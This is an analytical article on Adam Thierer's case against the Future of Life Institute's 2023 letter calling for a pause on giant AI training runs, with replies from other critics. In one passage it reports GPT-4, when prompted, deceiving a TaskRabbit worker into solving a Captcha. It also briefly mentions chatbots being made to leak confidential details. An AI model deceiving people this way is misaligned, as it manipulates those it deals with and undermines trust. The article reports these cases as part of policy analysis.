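# Adam Thierer's case against the 2023 "Pause Giant AI Experiments" letter

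## The pause letter and the analyst who opposed it

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from new technologies, published an open letter titled "Pause Giant AI Experiments". FLI asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months, and asked governments to impose the pause if the companies did not quickly agree to one. The letter appeared about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its newest language model, and more than 30,000 people have signed it. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, was an early opponent. He argued that a pause would be unworkable, harm innovation and be risky for democracies competing with China.

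The dispute was part of an older debate in technology policy over whether developers must show that a new technology is safe before they build it, or may build it freely while society deals with harms as they appear. Thierer had been writing about that question for at least a decade.

### What FLI asked for

The central request in the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was for every AI lab to immediately pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Training is the stage at which a developer computes a model's internal parameters from data, before anyone can use the model. A training run is one complete computation of this kind.

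FLI said the pause had to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors". Rivals would have no reason to stop if a lab paused in secret, and any major lab left out of the pause would gain the lead. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium", but FLI did not name the governments or the laws they might use. On the first day of press coverage, Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, pointed out that FLI had also not defined the "power" of a model or explained how anyone would verify that a lab had stopped.

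The Future of Life Institute (FLI) responded to the first point two days later. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), it proposed using compute, the total amount of computation in a training run, as a proxy for how powerful the resulting model will be. A pause could then cover every run above some threshold. A lab can estimate compute before a run begins, but it can observe the model's abilities only afterwards. Compute is still a rough measure, because a developer with a more efficient training method can get a stronger model from the same amount. FLI gave no figure for the threshold, and on verification it added little to the letter's general call to track large pools of computing power.

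The request was narrower than much of the reaction to it suggested. FLI wrote that it did not want "a pause on AI development in general". Research could continue, with more effort going toward making existing systems more accurate, safe, interpretable and robust. According to the FAQ, the pause would not affect the use of systems already on the market, and the labs it covered were "a very small pool of actors". Thierer missed this distinction at first. *What Policy Vision for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), his post on the technology policy blog Technology Liberation Front, described the letter as a call for a six-month freeze on the "deployment" of AI technologies. Such a freeze would have affected any company with an AI product to launch, not only the handful of labs whose largest training runs the letter sought to pause.

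FLI wanted the labs to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols with independent experts, and outside experts to audit the protocols. The protocols should ensure that any system built under them is "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That phrase, from criminal law, sets a very high standard, particularly for systems that FLI itself called unpredictable. The supporting footnote cites the AI principles of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, which require only that systems "do not pose unreasonable safety risk". This is a weaker test, and FLI did not explain how to get from one to the other.

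Alongside the pause, FLI wanted developers and policymakers to speed up work on governance. Its minimum list was:

- new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI;
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power;
- watermarking and provenance systems, to help people tell real material from synthetic and to trace leaked models;
- an auditing and certification system;
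- legal liability for harm that AI causes;
- public funding for technical research on AI safety;
- institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption that AI will bring, especially to democracy.

The Future of Life Institute conceded that building all of this would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It hoped the letter and the pause would help gather the political will for it.

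### Why FLI thought a pause was necessary

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) believed that competition was keeping AI labs from pausing on their own. If one lab stopped because its director thought the next generation of models might be dangerous, its competitors would carry on, and it would lose customers and influence without preventing the dangerous model from arriving. Every other director faced the same choice, so all of them would continue, including any who would prefer to stop. FLI wrote that the leaders of the main labs had publicly acknowledged the risks and would probably like a pause themselves, but "might feel competitive pressure to continue". It thought a public commitment by all the labs would relieve that pressure. FLI therefore called for a joint pause instead of relying on individual companies to hold back, and included the threat of a government moratorium in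 case the joint pause failed.

The argument also needs a reason to think that the next models might be dangerous. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) claimed that the labs were building systems that no one, "not even their creators", could understand, predict or reliably control. Developers set up a training process instead of writing out a large model's behavior line by line, so the finished model may have abilities that nobody planned, which FLI called "emergent capabilities". If that is right, a lab cannot know before a training run what the model will be able to do.

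The FAQ's examples vary in strength. Researchers showed in 2022 that a model for designing therapeutic drugs could also generate new biochemical weapons. This is evidence that people can misuse a model, not that a model can escape its developers' control. OpenAI had also documented that a user could prompt GPT-4 to trick a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, into solving a Captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. This is closer to FLI's worry, though the deception still began with a person's prompt.

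FLI then asked whether people should let machines flood public debate with propaganda, automate away all jobs, or become minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It argued that such choices should not fall to "unelected tech leaders". Developers, it proposed, should build powerful AI systems only once there is confidence that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, and that confidence should be stronger for systems with greater potential effects. OpenAI had recently written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced efforts to limit the growth of compute. FLI quoted this passage and disagreed only about the timing, replying, "That point is now."

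FLI replied briefly to the worry that other countries would catch up during a pause, and it cited human cloning and recombinant DNA research as fields in which scientists or governments had halted work before.

### Who signed

FLI's staff wrote the letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. The other signatories saw it only when FLI asked them to sign. It is dated 22 March 2023 but reached the press on 29 March, after someone shared the embargoed text on social media. Because the letter leaked before FLI had a proper process for checking signatures, pranksters were able to add the names of people who had not signed.

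Kahn reported more than 1,100 signatories that day. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. The Future of Life Institute's 5 May 2023 copy of the letter has 27,565 signatures and lists the most prominent names, among them Russell, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The list includes three research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, but nobody who gives OpenAI or Anthropic, another leading lab, as an employer. By August 2026 the total had reached 31,810, so close to nine in ten of the signatures date from the first six weeks.

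FLI acknowledged that not all signatories fully agreed with the letter. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, Bengio wrote that he signed partly because the field had accelerated unexpectedly, and complained that development was going ahead "at the expense of the precautionary principle and ethics". Thierer had spent years arguing against the precautionary principle.

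### Adam Thierer

Thierer has covered digital technology policy since 1991. The R Street Institute's staff biography, *Adam Thierer*, lists posts at the Cato Institute, the Heritage Foundation and the Progress and Freedom Foundation, then twelve years at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University, before the move to R Street in 2022. Thierer's books include *Permissionless Innovation* (2014, expanded 2016) and *Evasive Entrepreneurs and the Future of Governance* (2020).

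Thierer also sat on an AI commission that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the business lobby, set up in 2022. Former members of Congress John Delaney, a Democrat, and Mike Ferguson, a Republican, chaired it. The ten other members came from universities, think tanks and companies such as IBM, Salesforce and Bank of America. The commission held five field hearings and reported in March 2023, the same month as the pause letter.

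The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Commission on Artificial Intelligence Competitiveness, Inclusion, and Innovation* (2023) lists among its main findings that "a failure to regulate AI will harm the economy" and may diminish individual rights. The commission's members recommended that lawmakers apply existing laws first, write new ones only to fill gaps, and match the rules to the risk. They also favored soft law, meaning standards, codes of conduct and other informal rules that courts do not enforce directly. On the day of the report's release, Thierer endorsed it in the R Street Institute's *U.S. Chamber AI Commission Report Offers Constructive Path Forward*, which emphasizes flexibility and the danger of "overreach" but omits the finding about a failure to regulate. He soon wrote an essay against the pause with two other commissioners, Brent Orrell of the American Enterprise Institute and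 Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution.

### Two defaults for new technology

R Street published *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* (Thierer, 2023), Thierer's fullest statement of principle from this period, on 30 March 2023, according to his later testimony to Congress (Thierer, 2024). The paper came out one day after the letter reached the press, but its main target was the Biden administration's nonbinding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, released in October 2022. It argues that policymakers must choose as their default either the precautionary principle, which treats an innovation as guilty until proven innocent, or permissionless innovation, which treats it as innocent until proven guilty.

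Thierer (2016), in *Permissionless Innovation*, defined the precautionary principle more fully as the belief that society should curtail or disallow an innovation until its developers can prove that it will not cause harm. He defined permissionless innovation as the view that people should generally be free to experiment with new technologies and business models, unless someone makes "a compelling case" that an invention will bring serious harm. The two views differ on who bears the burden of proof. Thierer added that permissionless innovation is "not an absolutist position" and that precaution may sometimes be necessary, but he said its advocates must justify it case by case with a rigorous analysis of benefits and costs.

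In a precautionary system, a company that wants to sell an AI-driven robot to help elderly people around the house might have to write an impact assessment, file it with a federal agency and wait for a regulator's approval. Some academics have called this kind of regulator an "FDA for Algorithms", after the agency that approves new drugs. Under permissionless innovation, the company can start selling without waiting for approval. If the robot injures people, the Consumer Product Safety Commission can recall it, the victims can sue under product liability law, and the Federal Trade Commission can act if the company made deceptive claims about safety.

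Thierer based his case for the second approach largely on the history of American communications. For much of the twentieth century, telephone and broadcasting companies needed licenses and worked under price controls, and regulators often shielded incumbents from new competitors. Computing, by contrast, was "born free," in Thierer's phrase. Steve Jobs and Bill Gates needed no permit to launch a computer or a program. In 1997 the Clinton administration extended this treatment to online commerce, and American firms went on to dominate the internet. Thierer cited the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 as a warning about prior review. Assessments under that law were at first a few pages long, and now average more than 600 pages and take four and a half years.

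The history suggests that approval requirements can protect incumbents and cause long delays, but it is weaker evidence about the systems that worried FLI. A faulty home computer in 1980 could do limited damage, and its maker could fix the next version. Recalls and lawsuits also work only after a product has caused harm, and only if someone can still withdraw it. FLI asked for a pause at an earlier stage, the training run, because it feared systems that people might be unable to control once they existed. By Thierer's own standard, the question is whether FLI had made the "compelling case" that would justify an exception.

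### The idea of a technopanic

Thierer saw the alarm over AI as a "technopanic". *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (Thierer, 2013) defines the term as an "intense public, political, and academic response" to the emergence or use of media or technologies, "especially by the young". The idea adapts sociologist Stanley Cohen's work from the 1970s on "moral panics", episodes in which the press, politicians and other authorities treat some group or condition as a threat to society's values. Thierer's earlier examples included comic books and video games. On this account, a true panic is distinguished by an effort to demonize a technology and then control it.

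The article also treats "threat inflation" as the rhetorical device most crucial to every technopanic. Thierer borrowed the term from two foreign policy scholars, Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall, who define it as an attempt by elites to create more concern about a threat than "a disinterested analysis would justify". This makes "technopanic" hard to use neutrally. To call a public reaction inflated, rather than just intense, a critic needs an independent estimate of the danger, and in March 2023 FLI and its opponents disagreed about how large the danger was.

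Within days, in an April post on the Technology Liberation Front blog, Thierer (2023) wrote that an "AI technopanic" seemed to be growing faster than any other in his 31 years of work on technology policy. The post linked the pause letter with a much more extreme proposal from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought that FLI had not gone far enough and that governments should be willing to destroy data centers by airstrike. A year later, *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) quoted the 2013 definition again but stopped before the words about the young.

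## Thierer's case against the pause

Thierer set out his objections in three texts between April and June 2023. He wrote the first, the R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause*, with Orrell and Meserole. It came out on 6 April, eight days after the letter reached the press, and covers the drawbacks of delay, the reach of existing law and the rivalry with China. Thierer's "technopanic" blog post followed a day later. It mostly quotes the joint essay and a Bloomberg editorial, and adds that AI can be safe without "unworkable" pauses. *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a 31-page study that Thierer wrote alone, appeared in June. It argues that no one could enforce a pause worldwide and that trying to would be dangerous.

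Orrell, Thierer and Meserole described the letter as a call to "freeze deployment and research" on AI for six months, although FLI had asked to pause only the largest training runs. The blog post repeats the mistake, but the June study quotes the letter's request correctly. Some of the April arguments work only against the broader freeze.

### The cost of delay

The joint essay begins with medicine. The Chamber of Commerce commission had heard from researchers at the Cleveland Clinic about AI that detects strokes, heart attacks and cancers early, and about new treatments for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. A pause, the three wrote, "might mean delaying and foregoing these advances". They made a similar argument about energy. AI was already making nuclear fission reactors more efficient, and they expected it to help control fusion reactors, capture carbon and forecast the effects of climate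 change.

This objection has little force against the pause that FLI requested, though it would be powerful against a freeze on all deployment and research. A program that finds tumors in scans is usually a specialized model, far smaller than GPT-4, and hospitals could have kept using and improving it. The commission also published its report days before OpenAI released GPT-4, so the tools already in use at the clinic cannot have depended on anything more powerful than GPT-4.

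A narrower version of the argument is still plausible, which is that larger general-purpose models might speed up medical research in ways that specialized ones cannot, and a pause would postpone those gains. Orrell, Thierer and Meserole gave no example of such a gain or estimate of its size. They also wrote that many of the breakthroughs would "already take years" to pass through development and adoption. They meant this as a reason to trust existing regulation, but it also weakens their point about delay. If a treatment needs years of laboratory work and clinical trials, a language model that arrives six months late may not delay it, unless the other work cannot proceed without the model.

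In the June study, Thierer argued more generally that restrictions have hidden harms, such as products that nobody develops, higher prices, fewer jobs and lost chances to learn by trial and error. He also argued that the best answer to a technological risk is often more technology, so blocking innovation can leave people exposed to dangers that they might have overcome. These arguments apply to large training runs, but his historical examples are nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation, where he blamed half a century of regulation for slow progress. Those examples are better evidence of the harm from permanent controls than of the harm from a six-month pause.

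### The reach of existing law

Thierer and his co-authors also argued that existing laws already apply to AI. Civil rights law covers algorithms that discriminate, and consumer protection law covers companies that deceive customers. Agencies can recall defective products, regulators in fields such as medicine have their own rules, and courts can adapt the common law to new cases. Governments could then develop further tools in response to "actual, rather than anticipated, problems".

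Officials have supported the factual part of this claim. In later testimony to Congress, Thierer cited a joint statement in which the heads of four federal enforcement agencies affirmed their authority over automated systems. He also quoted the Massachusetts attorney general, who wrote in 2024 that state consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security laws apply to AI "just as they would in any other context".

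These laws mostly apply once a system is in use, which may be too late if a lab cannot control its model or thieves have copied it. FLI wanted the pause because of dangers like these, which the R Street Institute essay does not discuss. The legal argument is sound for many ordinary uses of AI but does not address FLI's main concern.

### Rivals that would not stop

The three authors argued that a "unilateral halt" would erode democracies' advantages over authoritarian competitors such as China. They pointed out that the Soviet Union had ignored a treaty against biological weapons and "raced ahead" with its own program.

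FLI had asked for a pause that would "include all key actors", not a unilateral halt. But its fallback was a moratorium by governments, and an American moratorium would not bind a lab in China. A partly successful campaign would likely have led some countries to pause and not others. The correction therefore weakens this argument less than the medical one.

In the June study, Thierer argued that no major power would give up AI capabilities while its adversaries were building theirs. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and immediately began a huge secret weapons program. South Africa and Iraq also ignored the treaty, which had no real means of enforcement. More than 30 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, refused to join the 1997 treaty banning land mines. Governments were also spending heavily on computing power, and Britain announced a plan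 to "turbocharge growth" through AI on the day the pause letter became news. Thierer added that a country that gave up AI capabilities might escape one danger but expose itself to another, which he called "risk substitution".

The biological weapons case shows only that a government can cheat on a treaty that has no inspections. Agreements with inspections may still work, and the study contains some evidence that they can. Thierer noted that the world had more than 63,000 nuclear weapons in the 1980s and fewer than 14,000 by 2023, and he gave international efforts some credit for the decline. He added that nobody can tell how much of it was due to treaties and how much to the great expense of making the weapons. The success of an AI agreement would therefore depend heavily on whether inspectors could detect a forbidden training run.

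### Policing computation

Thierer thought a pause would be hard to enforce. He quoted John Villasenor, a Brookings scholar, who had compared a pause on AI with controls on nuclear weapons. Inspectors can look for uranium and centrifuges because they are scarce, difficult to handle and useful for only a few purposes, whereas data and computing power are easy to obtain and have countless legitimate uses. Thierer added that computer code is intangible and that people can do AI research at home on ordinary consumer hardware.

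That last point is true of much AI research, but not of the training runs that FLI wanted to stop, which need thousands of specialized chips. At a Brookings Institution event in September 2023, transcribed as *Frontier AI Regulation*, Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman with a computer science degree, said that ChatGPT had needed about 25,000 expensive Nvidia chips and that "very few companies and countries" could work on such a scale. Thierer notes in his study that the Biden administration had begun to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. That policy makes sense only if governments can control chips to some degree, though Thierer expected other sellers to appear and buyers to get around the limits.

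His other worry was that enforcement might work too well. The study takes up the "vulnerable world hypothesis" of Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who argued that some future technologies could be so destructive that trial and error would be fatal. Bostrom considered five kinds of protection:

- stopping dangerous information from spreading;
- restricting access to materials and equipment;
- deterring wrongdoers by making it likelier that someone catches them;
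- greater caution and more risk assessment;
- surveillance, with the power to intervene before someone causes a disaster.

Thierer objected most strongly to surveillance. A reliable surveillance system would have to follow scientific work in every country in real time, and he saw little chance that the United Nations or anyone else could persuade all governments to allow it. Hostile states and terrorists would evade it, while honest scientists might abandon useful work for fear of losing trade secrets or angering officials. Whoever ran the system could also control people's communications and movements, and Thierer quoted another writer's warning that "global totalitarianism is its own existential risk".

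These arguments pose a dilemma: any enforcement strong enough to stop determined developers would also threaten everyone's freedom. The dilemma is real for a lasting worldwide ban on dangerous research. It is much less serious for a six-month pause among a few companies with very large data centers, because inspectors could check those sites without watching individual scientists. Thierer's objection applies more the longer a pause lasts. As training methods improve, smaller data centers can produce equally capable models, so inspectors would have to watch more sites.

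### What Thierer wanted instead

Thierer devoted about a third of the June study to his alternative. He put constant communication first, between governments and among developers, researchers and standards bodies. One of his models was the direct line that Washington and Moscow set up during the Cold War to reduce the risk of war. He admitted that dialogue "sounds like a clichéd and unsatisfying solution", but argued that it builds trust and gives countries a chance to change course in a crisis.

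The talks would draw on soft law. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. NIST developed it over several years with companies, researchers and other groups. Professional bodies such as the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers were preparing their own standards. Thierer compared this with the early internet, whose engineers managed without a global regulator by following the motto "running code and rough consensus". They kept the network working, agreed on as much as they could and continued to improve it.

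Thierer was also open to a new international organization, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency or the International Civil Aviation Organization. It could write voluntary best practices, help enforce them, and perhaps audit AI systems and award seals of approval. Small groups of allied countries could act when larger bodies were deadlocked, and narrow export controls could keep some technology from clearly hostile states.

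FLI also wanted audits and shared safety protocols. Thierer and FLI disagreed about whether labs should keep training larger models while others wrote the protocols, and whether governments should require compliance.

The voluntary standards Thierer favored share a weakness with the treaties he criticized. If China would break a binding agreement, it has no stronger reason to keep a voluntary one. A country loses less when a rival ignores voluntary standards, because it can drop them itself at any time. But labs can drop them too, so the standards are unlikely to restrain a lab that believes it must cut corners to keep up. FLI had argued that competition was already pushing labs to do this.

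### When Thierer accepts precaution

The June study allows exceptions to permissionless innovation. Thierer wrote that precautionary limits are easiest to justify when a harm is very likely, tangible or immediate, when it would be catastrophic or irreversible, or when it directly endangers people's lives. He thought some precaution might be necessary for widespread automated policing with facial recognition and for lethal autonomous weapons.

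It is unclear how many of these conditions a danger must meet. The loss of control that FLI feared would be irreversible and catastrophic, but in 2023 nobody could show that it was highly probable or immediate. FLI therefore had a case for precaution if one or two conditions are enough, but not if a danger must meet most of them. Thierer's examples suggest that he cared especially about tangibility. Armed drones already exist, and people can identify and track them, whereas he called controlling superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) a much more open-ended problem.

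Thierer also answered Bostrom's point that humanity cannot learn from a mistake that destroys it. He argued that this did not make precaution the right default, because halting invention worldwide was unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. His reply works against a general halt, which Bostrom did not want either, but it is weaker against a pause on one kind of training run. Thierer added that even where precaution is justified, soft-law measures "may be the only options available". He might therefore agree that a danger meets his test for precaution and still oppose a compulsory pause.

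### From "pause what?" to registration

Thierer repeated his case in stronger language at the Brookings event on 14 September 2023. He said the call to pause AI had no clear meaning: "Pause what, when, where, and how." He also said he had not seen a workable threshold for deciding which systems to restrict. This was a fair criticism of the letter, since FLI had proposed a compute threshold but never gave a figure. In a summary of the event on his blog, *Articles by Adam Thierer*, he accused some policymakers of accepting "a very real existential risk", namely authoritarian control of computing and science, to avoid a hypothetical one.

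He also told the panel that China had 227 of the world's top 500 supercomputers and the United States only 118. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, replied that such rankings mostly reflect machines built from general-purpose processors. Advanced AI depends on graphics chips, where American companies dominated, and Hendrycks thought this gave the United States a practical means of control.

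Thierer conceded more at this event than he had in the spring. He said that the country would need "more than self-regulation" and that AI companies' promises to the White House were not truly voluntary, because everyone understood that the government might punish a refusal. He supported some transparency and was "all right with certain types of registration". Another panelist, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, had proposed that developers of the largest models register them with a national agency and disclose the models' training data, size, known abilities and safety tests. Thierer did not endorse her plan. But any compulsory register would go beyond soft law and give officials some of the information they would need to enforce a pause.

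### A pause on regulation

In May 2024, R Street proposed a moratorium on new AI regulation. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, comments submitted to a House of Representatives working group in April 2025, Thierer (2025) urged Congress to take up the idea. His first choice was a federal law to override state and local rules that interfere with the national AI market. If Congress could not agree on one, he said it could instead block certain new AI rules at every level of government for a limited time, which he did not specify.

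Lawmakers across the United States had introduced more than 900 AI-related bills in the first three months of 2025, compared with 743 in all of 2024. Thierer feared that small companies could not afford to comply with dozens of conflicting laws. A "learning period" moratorium would give them room to grow and officials time to find out which problems needed new rules. Existing laws would still apply to AI. At a minimum, the moratorium would block state laws regulating the power or capabilities of the largest models, like the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

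A proposed moratorium on state AI laws failed in Congress in the summer of 2025. In September Thierer (2025) told a House subcommittee that it was "open season" for state regulation. He asked Congress either to try again to pass a moratorium or to override particular kinds of state law, starting with rules for the most advanced models. He said that NIST and its new Center for AI Standards and Innovation should oversee the safety and security of those models, and that Congress could give them more money and authority. Thierer thus accepted a federal role in supervising the systems that worried FLI, but not in stopping their development.

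FLI and Thierer each wanted a temporary moratorium while people learned more, FLI on training AI models and Thierer on state AI laws. Supporting one and opposing the other is consistent if one accepts Thierer's view that the burden of proof falls on those who would restrict innovation. He could also point out that Congress has the power to override state laws, whereas no authority can order every country to stop training models.

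Someone who does not share Thierer's default has less reason to be persuaded. A legislature can repeal a bad law, but a developer may be unable to recall a dangerous model. Thierer could answer that regulations often outlast their usefulness, but the precedents he chose suggest that limits on regulation can last just as long. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 temporarily banned certain internet taxes, and Congress made the ban permanent in 2016. A 2004 law that limits the regulation of commercial human spaceflight runs until 2028.

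A moratorium is also in some tension with the 2023 R Street Institute essay, in which Thierer and his co-authors promised new regulatory tools as actual problems arose. Legislators might have to wait even after a problem had become clear. Thierer's safeguard was that existing law would still apply, so his position depends heavily on how well that law covers the most advanced systems.

### The 2026 superintelligence bill

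In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders went further than the pause letter by announcing a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. He also renewed a call to pause advanced AI development. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he was the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. In the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Thierer and his colleague Nicholas Thielman wrote that the bill envisioned "comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computation" and contained some of the most radical measures in the history of American legislation.

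The charge of authoritarianism comes from Thierer's 2023 argument about surveillance, and it applies better to this bill than to the letter. FLI asked a few companies to stop for at least six months. A permanent ban would have to remain effective as chips and training methods improved, so officials would need to monitor a growing number of developers indefinitely. The argument about rivals is also stronger against the bill, because an act of Congress cannot by itself stop a lab in China.

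## Where other critics agreed with Thierer and where they did not

Many people besides Thierer opposed the pause letter, and several of them disagreed with him about most of AI policy. Some thought dangerous AI was decades away. Others thought AI was already harming people and needed stricter regulation, while Eliezer Yudkowsky expected it to kill everyone. Because people with such different views shared the objection, it is harder to dismiss as a product of Thierer's preference for permissionless innovation.

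### Defenders of innovation

Scientists, economists and journalists who wanted AI to develop quickly held the views closest to Thierer's. Fortune (2023) reported that Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who helped launch the research group Google Brain, called government pauses on poorly understood technologies "awful innovation policy". On 7 April, Ng discussed the letter online with Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and a Turing Award winner.

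LeCun wanted governments to regulate products and leave research alone. He thought it premature to design safety rules for human-level AI before anyone knew how such a system would work, and compared this to designing seat belts before the invention of the car. He said language models had a superficial grasp of reality. They were trained on about a trillion words, which a person would need some 22,000 years to read, whereas a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Ng suggested that human-level AI might take 30 to 50 years, so six months would make little difference. This argument is much weaker if such systems arrive sooner.

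LeCun was more open to regulation than Thierer. He cited drugs and aircraft as products that governments rightly regulate. Regulators must approve both before companies can sell them, and Thierer had warned against an "FDA for Algorithms" because it would require the same kind of approval.

Ng also rejected FLI's comparison with recombinant DNA. At a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, scientists agreed on containment rules for some genetic experiments. Ng thought they were right to do so because nobody can switch off an escaped virus. He considered AI different because governments can order a company to shut down its servers. Such an order would not work on a model that thieves had copied or that its developer had let anyone download. LeCun predicted in the same conversation that many models would soon run on modest hardware, possibly phones. Ng later sought out people who feared extinction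 from AI, citing a responsibility "to keep an open mind".

In his April blog post, Thierer quoted at length from Bloomberg Opinion's *An AI 'Pause' Would Be a Disaster for Innovation* (2023) and called one passage "100% right". There the editors criticized FLI's demand that developers build powerful systems only once there is confidence that the effects will be positive. They wrote that nobody can be fully confident of that about any technology, so the rule was "a formula for outright stagnation".

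But the editors did not object much to the pause itself. They thought six months would probably do little to halt AI, and found it "hard to see much harm" in a brief pause if it drew attention to safety. They feared the pause would grow into a general opposition to progress. Thierer also quoted these lines, without comment, although they conflict with the R Street Institute essay he had just co-written. He and his co-authors had claimed that limiting AI development "even temporarily" would create more strategic problems for democracies than it solved.

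If the Bloomberg editors were right, the case against the letter depends on what would have followed the six months. In *The permanent pause?*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the George Mason University economist Tyler Cowen recalled a Washington saying that nothing in politics is as permanent as the temporary. He complained that FLI had ignored public choice, the study of how incentives shape what politicians and officials do. In *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves*, Cowen (2023) described how the pause might be extended. He argued that even a voluntary pause would attract attention from Congress, that politicians would make it a partisan issue, and that nobody had settled what proof would allow the labs to resume. The last point identified a real gap, because the letter set a minimum length for the pause but no clear test for ending it.

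John Villasenor, the Brookings scholar Thierer quoted on enforcement, also worried about what would come next. In his Brookings article *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, he predicted that as the deadline approached, some people would demand an extension, others an end to the moratorium, and others new rules. He expected companies to find it hard to plan their hiring and research in the meantime.

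Villasenor accepted that companies may slow down if they choose, and objected only to a government moratorium. He wrote that no federal or state body had clear authority to impose one. The Federal Trade Commission is supposed to protect competition, but a moratorium would make competitors stop and restart at the same time. Congress has broader powers, but a company could argue that the First Amendment protects its right to train a model on lawfully obtained data. Villasenor called this argument good but untested. The argument is a problem for the government moratorium FLI proposed as a fallback, but not for a voluntary pause.

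In the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Bailey (2023) made a broader defense of trial and error. *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause.'* argued that people are very bad at foresight, especially about catastrophes. Forecasters had wrongly predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s and that three-quarters of animal species would die out by 2000. Optimists did little better when they predicted moon colonies and millions of driverless cars. Bailey preferred OpenAI's plan to release weaker systems first and learn from them.

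Failed predictions are a reason to doubt both FLI's fears and any assurance that the next model will be safe. A better argument against the pause is that people can learn from weaker systems, provided that their faults resemble those of stronger ones and early mistakes are small enough to correct.

### Researchers who put present harms first

The first footnote in FLI's letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Four of its authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, responded two days after the letter reached the press. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of FLI's recommendations, such as watermarking, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" leads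 people to imagine a sentient being behind the text and draws attention away from companies that exploit workers, concentrate power and increase inequality.

*Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, which Gebru's research institute DAIR published, called for regulation focused on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labor practices. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, likewise said the letter "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now".

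The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most detailed version of this case. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, agreed with FLI that misinformation, effects on work and safety were among the main risks of AI. They thought FLI had chosen a speculative form of each:

- FLI feared floods of propaganda, but distributing propaganda is harder than writing it. Narayanan and Kapoor worried more about people trusting mistaken answers. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles, and later found errors in 41 of them.
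- FLI asked whether machines should take all the jobs. AI companies were already using artists' work without payment, and workers who filtered toxic material for ChatGPT earned less than $2 an hour.
- FLI feared a loss of control over civilization. Users had already extracted confidential details from chatbots, and attackers might soon hijack AI assistants that had access to personal data.

A pause on new training would fix none of these problems, because the models that caused them were already in use. Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that containment suited nuclear weapons better than language models, which are far cheaper to build. A compressed version of Meta's LLaMA, a model in the same class as GPT-3, could already run on a 2020 laptop. Narayanan and Kapoor proposed regulating applications through product safety and consumer protection law.

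Like these researchers, Thierer thought that critics of AI had inflated the danger, that containment was impractical, and that product safety and consumer protection law should deal with harms. But he feared that alarm would lead to too much regulation, while they feared that it would help companies avoid regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the letter advertised AI companies' products by making AI seem more powerful than it was, and gave the companies an excuse to keep their models secret. They also suggested taxing AI companies to fund the arts, which is far from the permissionless innovation that Thierer supports.

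Not all of these critics dismissed extreme risk. Techdirt quoted Narayanan as calling such fears "valid long-term concerns" that people had repeatedly used to divert attention from present harms. In August, Bender returned to the subject in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, which lists wrongful arrests, expanding surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography among the existing dangers.

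The charge of distraction is correct only if attention to future risks reduces attention to present ones. That may be true, but the critics gave little evidence for it. FLI's proposals for audits, legal liability and new regulators could help with both kinds of harm, and FLI acknowledged discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers in its FAQ. But the researchers were right that the pause itself would do nothing for people already being harmed by existing systems.

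### Yudkowsky and the airstrikes

In TIME on 29 March, Yudkowsky wrote that a six-month moratorium would be better than none, but that he had not signed the letter because he thought it understated the danger. He expected everyone on Earth to die if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under current conditions, and he thought making such a system safe might take 30 years or more. Like Bostrom, he argued that humanity could not learn from a fatal mistake.

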